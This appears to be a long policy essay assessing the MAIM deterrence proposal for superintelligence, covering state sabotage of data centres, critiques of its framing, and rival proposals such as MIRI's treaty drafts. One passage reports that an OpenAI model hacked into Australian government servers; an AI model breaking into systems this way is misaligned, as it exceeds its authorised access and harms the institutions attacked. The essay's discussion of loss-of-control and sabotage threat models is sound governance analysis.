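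Defenders of MAIM can reasonably reply that if the red line forbids only a recursion, states can compete for an advantage in ordinary AI without crossing it. No company was able to run a full recursion in late 2026, so the fourth prediction has not yet faced its hardest test. But for the same reason, MAIM can't be credited with the restraint so far, since companies have not refrained from anything they were able to do.

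### Russia

Russia should be the state most tempted by sabotage, because it has little chance of building superintelligence first. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, one of the clearest statements of MAIM's first premise by any leader. In November 2025 he called for a national task force on generative AI and said that Russia must not depend on foreign models.

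European governments have accused Russia of many acts of sabotage since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, including arson and attacks on railways. These accusations suggest that Russia is willing to risk sabotaging NATO members. But the attacks seem meant to weaken support for Ukraine, and Putin has said that Russia should respond to foreign AI by building its own.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

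American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They had not held another by late 2025, when Xi Jinping's remarks to Trump about AI suggested that China might want to resume the dialogue, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University.

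Xi then visited the White House in September. On the second day of his trip, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the visit was a chance for the US and China to agree on guard rails, because a rogue AI or one in the wrong hands could start a war that nobody wanted.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to drive states towards inspections. China was already offering other routes to cooperation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, its action plan of July 2025 and its proposal for a new international AI organisation. The agreement in May suggests that governments will start talking without a public threat of sabotage. But letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be a much bigger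 concession than agreeing to talk, and states might still need a threat before they accepted it.

### Data centres in the Iran war

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in March 2026 are the clearest case of a government using physical force against the buildings AI depends on. Iranian state media said Iran attacked the Bahrain site because it helped the American military, which is an ordinary wartime reason for attacking communications or logistics. That reason has nothing to do with stopping an AI project before it succeeds, so the attacks don't count as evidence for MAIM.

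In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments regarded missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. A year later, Iran had attacked several, which weakens this argument against the proposal because other governments now know that it can happen. But Iran was already under heavy bombing and had less to lose by escalating, so its attacks are little evidence of whether China would attack an American data centre in peacetime.

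The war may also make future attacks harder to interpret. According to JRJ, Chen writes that AI moved from a supporting to a key role in the fighting by combining intelligence, identifying targets and helping commanders decide. As armies rely more on AI, their enemies will have a military reason to attack data centres in any war. If China hit American data centres during a war over Taiwan, American leaders might be unable to tell whether it wanted to blind their forces or to stop a recursion, and the two aims would call for different responses.

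### Three ways to read the record

Abecassis's question has at least three possible answers. Governments may have no strong reason to sabotage AI projects, as Mazarr's account implies. They may have a reason, but one still too weak to act on, because superintelligence seems distant and few officials take it seriously. Or they may be secretly threatening and sabotaging one another.

The lack of public threats barely helps to choose between these three answers. Suppose someone starts by thinking all three equally likely, and puts the chance of a year without a public threat at 95 percent if the incentives are absent, 90 percent if they are weak, and 70 percent if states are acting in secret, since secrets sometimes leak. After one such year, the three probabilities are about 37, 35 and 27 percent. The numbers are invented, but similar ones would give much the same result.

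Secret preparations are quite plausible. American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, and historians published many of the documents only decades later. Trump's June order called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could include such preparations. China's Ministry of State Security does publicise some attacks. In October 2025 it accused the American National Security Agency of hacking China's national time service. It might also publicise American sabotage of an AI laboratory, but only if it recognised the sabotage.

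Secret sabotage would show that states want to disrupt their rivals' AI projects and can do so, but that is only part of the theory. Deterrence also requires the rival's leaders to know about the threat, if only through a private warning, so a campaign that its victims mistook for software bugs would not be MAIM working as intended.

The following evidence would separate the three answers better than silence does.

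| Evidence | Incentives absent | Incentives still weak | Activity secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked or declassified plans | Agencies spied mainly to copy technology | Officials studied sabotage but leaders did not approve it | Leaders approved operations against particular projects |
| Records of private talks | Diplomats discussed trade and general safety | Each side asked what the other would consider dangerous | One side warned the other about a particular project |
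| Reactions to the first recursion | Rivals try to copy it or catch up | Rivals begin to make threats and demand inspections | The project suffers unexplained failures, or stops after a private warning |

The public record so far fits Hendrycks's description of MAIM in his 2025 interview, as a possible future, better than the paper's claim that MAIM already describes the world. American, Chinese and Russian leaders all describe AI as a contest for power, and the United States and China have cyber capabilities that they could use against AI projects. But their public statements and orders contain no red line for AI research, and their companies openly pursue superintelligence.

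If the second answer is right, threats should become more common as AI research becomes more automated. Chen's ministry has shifted its emphasis somewhat in that direction. In August 2025 it warned about training data polluted with false or biased content (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*), and a year later Chen named particular American models as a danger. A few statements can't establish a trend. A demand from Beijing that an American company keep people in charge of its AI research would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it came with a warning about what China would do if the company refused.

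## Whether the proposal describes preventive attack or helps to legitimize it

A Chinese official drafting a warning of sabotage could borrow much of it from the American literature on MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that a threat to sabotage it can be a proportionate response. They offer this partly as a forecast of how frightened states will reason and partly as a defence of that reasoning. Some critics worry that the forecast will help bring about the predicted attacks by giving governments a respectable argument for them.

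### Four claims under one name

The term MAIM covers at least four claims, and people who disagree about it are often disagreeing about different ones:

1. States have an incentive to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence.
2. That incentive produces a stable standoff.
3. States should preserve the standoff, for example by leaving their AI projects exposed.
4. Saying all this in public does no harm.

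The attacks on Osirak and on Iran's nuclear sites show that states sabotage technology they fear, but a world in which such attacks happened often would not be stable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a hair-trigger standoff because they thought both sides might act on the incentive to attack. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Hendrycks announced the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, thought the same pressures would lead to a better outcome, "mutually assured cooperation". In the commenter's view, if one state seemed about to win, its allies and enemies would both want assurances about safety and would negotiate for them long before attacking.

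A standoff could also be stable but not worth preserving. Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States would give up a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. An American who cared a lot about that goal might prefer to race even if MAIM worked as intended.

Delaney later set out this choice as a comparison of three futures: a war that MAIM sets off, a long slowdown negotiated by the United States and China, and an American race that China doesn't stop. In this comparison, the value of the slowdown is the chance that researchers solve the alignment problem (how to make a superintelligence do what people want) multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. The value of the race is calculated the same way, except that researchers have less time and the United States dominates the future.

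Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an American official values a shared future at 90, an American-dominated one at 100, a nuclear war at 10 and a loss of control at 0. Researchers solve alignment with 80 percent probability in a slowdown and 50 percent in a race, so the slowdown is worth 72 and the race 50. If w is the chance that MAIM ends in war instead of a slowdown, the official should prefer MAIM when

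72(1 − w) + 10w > 50

or when w is below 35 percent. An official who gives alignment a 70 percent chance in a race would value the race at 70, and would accept MAIM only if the risk of war was below 3 percent. A Chinese official who agreed with the first American about everything except the value of American domination, and put that at 20, would prefer MAIM at any risk of war short of certainty. All three could hold identical views about what states will do.

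Delaney's 25 percent estimate covers only the chance that threats or attacks will delay AI development by at least six months. Delaney separately considers whether the resulting regime would last for years or decades, or whether some country would attempt a secret breakout, and thinks the answer depends mostly on verification. Combining the proposal's claims also lowers confidence. Someone who gives 80 percent to the incentive, 80 percent to stability if the incentive exists, and 80 percent to preserving the standoff if it is stable should give only 51 percent to all three together.

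Publicity is a separate issue, since a government could leave its data centres exposed and warn Beijing through diplomats without publishing any doctrine. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM will work but are glad that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about it, because they would rather people did this analysis while things are relatively quiet.

### Forecast and advice in the same texts

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang titled one section of their paper "MAIM Is the Default Regime" and the next "How to Maintain a MAIM Regime". The two titles are consistent, since a default can decay. The ABM Treaty, for example, preserved a vulnerability that both superpowers already had. But their account of whether the regime already exists changes from text to text. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the executive summary that Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality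 of Deterring ASI*, the world is "already approaching" something like nuclear deterrence. In an essay published in Time the same week, they wrote that the world "may soon enter" such a dynamic, and that they expected MAIM to become the default as nations woke up to the possibility.

If AI projects are already deterred by the threat of sabotage, leaders only have to notice it. But if this deterrence will take hold once leaders recognize the danger from rival projects, anyone who alerts them helps to cause it, and it is fair to ask whether they should.

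The authors hedge their advice much less than their description of MAIM. In a Time essay, they wrote that the United States "must make clear" that any rival's destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation, and that offence, or at least a credible threat of it, was probably the best defence. They called MAIM a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation. That is hard to reconcile with mutual vulnerability, since a standoff that deters both sides equally gives neither an advantage. The essay was for American readers, and a Chinese reader could easily read it as a plan to hold China back.

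In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, the advocacy group's executive director, said that the paper was "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action" and that policymakers had to put the strategy into practice. Krovi was talking about the whole strategy, including chip security and domestic manufacturing, so the statement isn't specifically a call for sabotage. But it describes MAIM as a deterrence strategy, and calling for the strategy to be put into practice treats it as a proposal rather than a forecast. Abecassis also read it as a proposal. In the essay for MIRI, he describes a regime in which states limit their own AI development and use the threat of sabotage "to coerce rivals to do the same".

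Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs "a descriptive and a normative point". They chose to test only the descriptive one, and said they didn't know whether the United States would have to accept MAIM or whether it should. Delaney later read the paper as defending both points.

Two people replied to Wildeford and Delaney in defence of MAIM. One refers to a section of the paper as something "we discuss", which suggests that this person is one of its three authors but doesn't show which one. The other, who wrote of "effective hardening", offers personal views and refers to "the paper" with slight detachment, so may or may not have worked on it.

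This second commenter agreed that the paper was ambiguous ("This could have been clearer in the paper") and then separated its description from its advice more clearly than anyone else on MAIM's side. The description is that AI projects need huge concentrations of computing power, that states can watch and cripple them, and that states have reason to do so if a rival is pulling far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The advice is that states should work to keep projects vulnerable as the facts change, for instance if AI needs less centralised computing or companies improve their security. On this version, the description could be accurate in 2025 and false by 2030, and the advice would start to matter at about the time the description stopped being true.

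In March 2025, MAIM was the name for the default situation. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) were using it for a framework into which states could redirect an impulse towards sabotage that exists anyway. They now treated the default as dangerous, and wrote that MAIM's measures would convert "the default regime of unstructured preemption" into something steadier. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't have to claim that the present situation is stable. A note from Khoja, published with the paper, suggests that it perhaps argues for AI deterrence better than the original did. But the September version also has less evidence to support it, because every real act of sabotage now confirms that the default is dangerous without showing that the framework would work.

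### Attacks, threats and the word "preemptive"

The texts also differ on whether rivals will attack or only threaten to, and on what kind of attack it would be.

| Text | What rivals are expected to do |
| --- | --- |
| *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, executive summary | They "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects" |
| Time, the week of the paper's release | They "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power" |
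| Center for AI Safety newsletter on the paper | They "would likely threaten or employ preventive sabotage" |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | They meet a bid for dominance with "the threat of preventive sabotage" |
| Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025 | They "would likely threaten to preemptively sabotage" a project |

The Time essay about threats came out in the same week as the summary about attacks, which doesn't support reading the difference as a retreat under criticism. The two were probably meant as parts of one idea. But the difference matters to a government trying to apply it. MAIM works as intended when the threat is enough and no attack follows, so a forecast that states will sabotage their rivals is a forecast that deterrence will fail at least some of the time.

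The change from "preventive" to "preemptive" matters more for legitimacy. Lawyers and the public find a preemptive attack much easier to excuse, because the danger it answers seems imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja justify the word by describing a superintelligence project as an imminent threat to its rivals' survival. That description may be fair for the last weeks of a recursion, but it is hard to defend for most of the period in which MAIM would operate. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, and sabotage in the early months would be preventive.

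The word "retaliation" has a similar problem. To retaliate is to respond to something the other side has done, so calling sabotage retaliation implies that building the AI was the first attack. The Time essay warns of retaliation against a destabilizing project, but Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation.

### The charge that MAIM makes attack respectable

The moderator who picked Hendrycks's announcement for LessWrong's curated list made the sharpest short version of this charge. They admired much of the paper, including its candour about missile strikes, but were unhappy that it presented things its authors wanted as "inevitable to happen" while also arguing that they were good ideas. This felt to the moderator like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy, and they had noticed the same pattern in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series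 on the race to superintelligence.

Calling an attack inevitable shifts responsibility away from the people who propose it. Colleagues can ask a minister who proposes to disable a foreign data centre what gives their country the right, but they are unlikely to ask if the minister says that every great power will do this anyway and the only choice is whether to do it in an orderly way. The 2025 paper was worded fairly carefully. It said that "some leaders may contemplate" attacks on data centres and attributed to those leaders the argument that letting one state dominate or destroy the world would be worse. Hendrycks and Khoja made the judgement themselves when they wrote that disrupting a recursion would clearly be warranted.

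Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr credits guaranteed retaliation for the nuclear peace, whereas a doctrine of sabotage would institutionalise the first strike. Military staffs would plan and rehearse such strikes and compete for money to get better at them, and a president in a crisis would have the option ready to use.

Another LessWrong post, *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, argues that MAIM leads to a "Hot War" even if states adopt all the recommended measures, and criticizes the paper for dismissing a moratorium as aspirational but not viable. The post asks why people with such influence don't campaign instead for a planned pause, to begin when experts agree that the risk of extinction exceeds three in a million, the limit Compton set for the first atomic test. Influential people do make an option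 somewhat less realistic by calling it unrealistic. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave reasons for doubting a voluntary pause, and the usefulness of a pause doesn't make those reasons wrong.

The discussion under Hendrycks's announcement contains a little evidence that the language of deterrence changes what people are willing to say. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a moratorium. According to the moderator, people made fun of this, and some later argued that it was among the worst things anyone had done for AI policy. Two years later, a paper that included missile strikes was received respectfully. One commenter thought the proposals were not so different at a high level, but that Yudkowsky's had lacked an escalation ladder and other details from which a neutral reader could tell that he understood how much he was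 asking for.

An idea that had recently sounded mad may have come to sound responsible because it was put in the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. Other possible explanations are that worry about AI had become much more common by 2025, as the same discussion notes, and that a former chief executive of Google co-wrote the paper. Another participant, who described being deep inside the Washington policy world, was puzzled that anyone had ever thought the idea a gaffe. People in that world would consider it a gaffe to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force. If that view is typical, national security officials were already willing to consider force before MAIM, and most of the people whose minds it changed were AI researchers.

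### Self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND researchers that calling the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total power is the one acting unilaterally. Its rivals didn't choose the contest, have no say in the risk of a loss of control, and may lose the ability to respond if they wait for proof of hostile intent. Threatening the project, on this argument, preserves an existing balance. Even the builder's allies would have reason to be gravely concerned, because an AI that escaped would endanger them too.

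The self-defence argument is a strong reply to the charge of aggression, but it doesn't rebut the description of the proposal as unilateral and coercive, because self-defence can be both. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to pressure reluctant states into accepting arrangements that are good for everyone. That pressure is coercion, whether or not it is justified. The remaining dispute is over when a state has done enough to deserve it.

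Hendrycks and Khoja set a loose standard for when a rival would sabotage a project. They write that "ASI [artificial superintelligence] projects are disrupted whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", which leaves the judgment to a rival that could be honestly mistaken. They also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote the heads of two of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" because AI can help to make smarter AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has imagined doing a decade of research in a year or a month. If running a recursion is a bid for dominance, and a bid for dominance is an act of war, then several American companies have published plans to commit an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably reply that plans are not yet acts, but a frightened government might respond to the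 plans alone, and it could cite American authors to justify doing so.

The list of provocations also tends to grow. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state hardened its AI project and carried on despite both milder acts of sabotage and demands for transparency, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider further steps. The commenter who wrote of effective hardening listed ways a state might subvert MAIM, such as dispersing its computers or concealing its progress, and could "totally imagine this being seen as an act of war" once AI mattered enough to governments. The commenter agreed, though, that this would reverse the status quo.

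But a state that only wanted to protect its companies from thieves would do many of the same things. Trump's June 2026 order to improve the security of American data centres fits either reading. Hendrycks and Khoja require the builder to have refused talks and ignored warnings first, so ordinary security measures alone don't meet their standard. Still, a state that rejects another's right to sabotage it will refuse to negotiate about sabotage, and under this standard its refusal counts as evidence against it.

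The word "considered" makes the claim about acts of war ambiguous. It could be a forecast that some leaders will treat a bid for superintelligence as they would treat an attack, which is plausible. It could also be a judgement that they would be right to do so, which needs an argument about who may use force and when. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defence against an armed attack. Wildeford and Delaney object that governments probably won't easily come to see large training runs or data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting" of sabotage by states that fear for their survival. Such states would then have little trouble justifying sabotage to their citizens and other countries.

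A norm that let states sabotage AI projects they feared would give Russia the same right as the United States. To be safe, the norm would need a limit that outsiders could check, such as a requirement to give prior warning or show evidence of unsupervised recursion, or a ban on attacks that kill people. The escalation ladder provides part of this by putting milder measures first, but nobody has proposed who would judge whether a government had followed it in good faith.

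### Publication compared with silence

Defenders of the proposal can argue that leaders will be tempted by sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it. American officials planned attacks on China's nuclear plants in the 1960s without any published doctrine to encourage them. If leaders are going to resort to sabotage anyway, it is better for them to have considered beforehand which measures are mild and what their rival would take as a warning. An improvised attack is more likely to hit the wrong place or to look like the start of a war.

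Publication could also help create the common knowledge that deterrence needs. If the American and Chinese governments each secretly plan to sabotage any recursion the other starts, but each believes the other has no such plan, neither is deterred and both may start a recursion. Public discussion could correct these beliefs, though Wildeford and Delaney remark that the paper may not do so.

The effect of publishing the proposal depends partly on whether analysts already knew the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts already understand it, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China was probably not yet aware of it. If the analysts already knew the argument, publication can't have given them a new idea that would tempt them to attack, but it might still have helped by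 showing each side that the other knew it too. If they didn't know, publication had more power both to deter and to provoke.

A paper by three people outside government can make an argument common knowledge, but only a government can show that it is ready to act on that argument, by announcing a policy or by preparing in ways that its rival can see. The advice in Time is therefore the most consequential part of the proposal. An official American statement that destabilizing projects will provoke retaliation would give China a reason to hold back. It would also set the precedent that critics fear, which other governments could quote, and the threat itself may be unlawful.

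More openness could lead to fewer attacks or more, depending on which of two effects is larger. Builders who expect sabotage should start fewer recursions, but rivals who regard sabotage as legitimate should carry out more of it, sometimes against harmless projects. The numbers below are invented.

| | Silence | Publicity, builders listen | Publicity, builders mostly don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
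| Chance that a state starts a recursion | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that a rival attacks it if so | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a mistaken attack if there is no recursion | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Total chance of an attack | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of a recursion that nobody attacks | 30% | 4% | 8% |

When builders listen, publicity doesn't change the risk of an attack and nearly eliminates unopposed recursions. When they mostly don't, the risk of an attack rises by three-quarters, but unopposed recursions still become much rarer. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence might accept the last column, but someone who mainly fears war would want to know which column describes the world before governments announce anything. There is no good way to find out, because builders' restraint can't be tested until they can run a recursion.

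Delaney is unusually frank that supporting MAIM means trying to change what governments believe. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney's list of measures includes making China more aware of the risks of racing and more worried about them, and writing contingency war plans so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival's AI have better options. For people who prefer the race, the measures include hardening data centres and committing the United States to severe retaliation. Delaney thinks spending on verification, alignment research and better American oversight of AI companies is worthwhile in both cases, so it appears on neither list. None of these measures requires anyone to announce that data centres are legitimate targets.

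### Whether race language feeds the race

In 2018, before MAIM was proposed, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage is dangerous even if no race is under way, because the description can discourage cooperation and careful deliberation and help start the race. The case for MAIM uses such language freely. The Time essay presenting the proposal opens by describing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a dangerous turning point in "the global AI race", and the proposal's executive summary calls superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security".

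Abraham and colleagues' model shows how words could have this effect on perfectly rational governments. With the earlier payoffs for the coordination game, in which each country does best by matching its rival, a country that holds back gets 60 if its rival also does and 10 if the rival accelerates. A country that accelerates gets 50 and 30. If q is the probability that the rival will accelerate, speeding up is the better choice when

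50(1 − q) + 30q > 60(1 − q) + 10q

which is true when q is above one-third. A government that puts the chance at 30 percent holds back, and one that puts it at 35 percent races. Near that point, a few alarming essays could matter a great deal. A government that was already sure its rival was racing, or sure that it wasn't, would do the same thing whatever anyone wrote.

In this model, MAIM's two claims have opposite effects. The claim that rivals are tempted by a decisive victory raises q, while the claim that they will sabotage whoever tries lowers the payoff from speeding up. The net effect depends on which claim influences officials more. American leaders have publicly repeated the fear of a Chinese victory far more often than any fear of Chinese sabotage, so the claim that encourages racing seems to spread more easily. But this was already true before the paper appeared in March 2025,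 so it would be unfair to blame the paper for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues had a reason to write for the national security world. The LessWrong moderator praised the paper as a serious attempt to explain the danger to officials who don't already assume that AI could be catastrophic. Another commenter liked that MAIM can work even if governments don't accept the alignment problem, as long as they think superintelligence is possible. Arguments about rivalry reach people who aren't persuaded by arguments about safety, but those people may come away remembering only the rivalry.

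The moderator's remark about self-fulfilling prophecy is an impression, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is a conceptual argument, and Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that norms will shift rests on an analogy with MAD. A randomised survey could provide better evidence on part of the question. Researchers could give one group an article that presents sabotage as something states will do, a second group the same facts with the advice that their own country should prepare for it, and a third group an unrelated article about AI. They would then ask all three groups whether their government should disable a rival's data centre. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 45 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

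That is feasible with members of the public but not with the officials who would decide. With 95 officials per group, the survey would reliably detect a jump only if it were about 20 points or more. Internal memos like those on China's bomb will probably be better evidence about officials. Historians could search them for the arguments officials used and where they got them.

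## Other proposals for deterring or stabilizing the race

The idea of using force against data centres is older than MAIM. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other states would have to be willing to bomb it. Yudkowsky wanted them to fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, though he has since said he wasn't suggesting nuclear strikes.

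Under MAIM, states may keep advanced AI as long as no one tries to monopolize it. Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium would apply even to those enforcing it, because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

The plan is weakest if the holdout has nuclear weapons. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought it made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 percent. The second judgment doesn't follow from the probability alone. Suppose extinction would be twice as bad as a nuclear war, a project has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and one airstrike would end the danger for good. The strike reduces expected harm unless it has more than a 40 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. But the commenter expected the United States to have to bomb China repeatedly,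 and five strikes that each carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war carry a combined risk of 41 percent.

### MIRI's treaty proposals

MIRI's later proposals keep the threat of force but set rules for its use. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that force is easier to avoid when it comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn.

An early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes an international agency under a council of 15 states, which would make most decisions by majority vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), those two countries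 would at first be the only members of its governing council, and both would have to agree to its decisions.

Both versions would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. People could keep using existing models.

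An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and training might use half of that capacity. A hidden cluster of 16 would therefore need about four years to reach the banned amount. Colossus 2, the most powerful data centre in Epoch AI's database, could in principle reach it in about 23 minutes. Inspectors could tolerate missing a few small clusters, but they would have to watch the large ones continuously.

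Better algorithms would make runs below the limit more dangerous, so both versions also restrict research into training methods. Such research is harder to police than chips. The early draft suggests that inspectors might interview AI researchers and monitor where they live and work.

If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, they could launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities. An attacker would have to limit the harm to civilians, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. MAIM has no such review, because each rival judges for itself.

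The review would be weakest in the most dangerous case, an attack by the United States on a Chinese laboratory or by China on an American one, because either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The early draft avoids this through majority voting and has its members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. But states outside the treaty would not have made that promise, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

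Countries that refuse to join could also undermine the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI's governance team replies that a coalition doesn't need every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

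Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say that governments don't yet have the political will. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then adding advance notice of major training runs, and then negotiating limits. The first two steps look feasible. The last would require both governments to stop their leading companies from training better general models, possibly for decades, and neither has shown any wish to do that.

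### Earlier red lines

In an earlier essay for MIRI, Abecassis suggested using threats alone to get part of this result. He would draw red lines at advanced chip factories and large data centres to deter rivals from developing advanced AI at all. He is also interested in combining the threats with promises to share AI's benefits.

The strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages an action not yet taken, from compellence, which forces someone to stop or undo one. Compellence is usually harder because the other side has to back down in public. A red line against factories and data centres that already exist would require compellence. A red line against new construction only would be easier to respect, but it would freeze an American lead in computing power that China might not accept.

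### The Threat of Sabotage regime

Barnett and Scher describe a regime, similar to MAIM, in which mutual threats keep AI at a low level without any formal agreement. They don't know whether it is likely or how stable it would be. It depends on breakout time, here the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the level its rivals tolerate. The regime holds only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < breakout time

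For example, a rival might need two months to discover a project, one month to decide how to respond and one month to disable it. With a total of four months, the rival can act in time if breakout takes six months, but not if automated research cuts breakout to three.

Inspections could shorten the time needed to detect a violation. States could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete AI systems that can automate research. Barnett and Scher expect deletion to be difficult to verify because a model, unlike a battleship, is a set of files that somebody can copy and hide.

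As under MAIM, security would have to stop terrorists but not rival governments. States might also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Barnett and Scher even ask what a "palatable and viable version" of placing bombs under each other's data centres would be. The question is reasonable because sabotage may not work indefinitely. The victim learns from each attack which weakness to fix, so the saboteur could eventually run out of methods.

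They rate the risk of war under this regime as high, as they do for an American race to dominate the world, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They would use the regime as a step towards an "Off Switch", their name for the monitoring, laws and institutions that would let countries halt AI together. Their reason is that the United States and China might still rush towards superintelligence for profit, even if neither feared the other.

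### Deterrence compared with racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, compares deterrence with racing and with cooperation. It starts from the usual argument for racing, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The paper argues that a race makes catastrophe more likely and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone, so it lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1. It also raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because deterrence and cooperation could make restraint safer. With these payoffs, each country does best by holding back if its rival does.

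They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but the result depends heavily on the last step. If mutual restraint were still worth 3, a country might as well race, because it would lose nothing against a restrained rival and would get 1 instead of 0 against a rival that raced. The argument therefore works only if deterrence or cooperation makes restraint more attractive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are confident only about cooperation.

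They expect deterrence to become more dangerous as security improves and missiles become the only remaining threat. A leading project could speed this up by using many AIs to find and fix its security flaws. If the project had also started hiding its work, a rival might fire at the wrong data centre and start a nuclear war. Deterrence could also encourage governments to build AI that seeks power, since they would want systems that could defeat a strong opponent.

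But a race could also lead to nuclear war, and *Against racing to AGI* doesn't settle whether racing or deterrence is riskier. It recommends cooperation and leaves open whether states should pursue deterrence as well. A few years of deterrence might give them time to negotiate or make them too hostile to try.

### Punishment by a future superintelligence

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement among countries and companies that anyone who secretly breaks a widely endorsed rule on AI should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would learn of the agreement from its training data and impose the penalty. If it had roughly human values, it would recognise treachery and might refuse to reward makers who had broken the rule. The proposal needs no inspectors or changes to data centres, so it would cost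 very little and could reinforce any other agreement.

Manheim acknowledges that the AI might not care, but says building such an untrustworthy system would be even more foolish. That may not persuade a government that thinks it can train an AI to obey its leaders. Suppose such a government expects to gain 100 units from superintelligence and sees a 20 percent chance that the AI would punish it instead. The punishment would have to be worse than a loss of 400 units to deter the government. A government could also convince itself, and perhaps its AI, that its rival had cheated first.

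### Refusing to accept MAIM

A leading state could also protect its AI projects from sabotage by combining hardening, secrecy and threats of retaliation, as Wildeford and Delaney describe. This approach still relies on the threat of force but directs it at saboteurs. It forbids only interference, and it preserves the chance of a decisive American victory.

That chance is also the main problem, because China would see a rival hiding its progress, blocking every way to stop it and preserving the option of dominance. China's best time to attack would therefore be before the hardening was finished. The threat of retaliation would also do little to deter covert sabotage. And if the United States lost control of its AI, the hardening would make it more difficult for anyone else to intervene.

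### Resilience instead of sabotage

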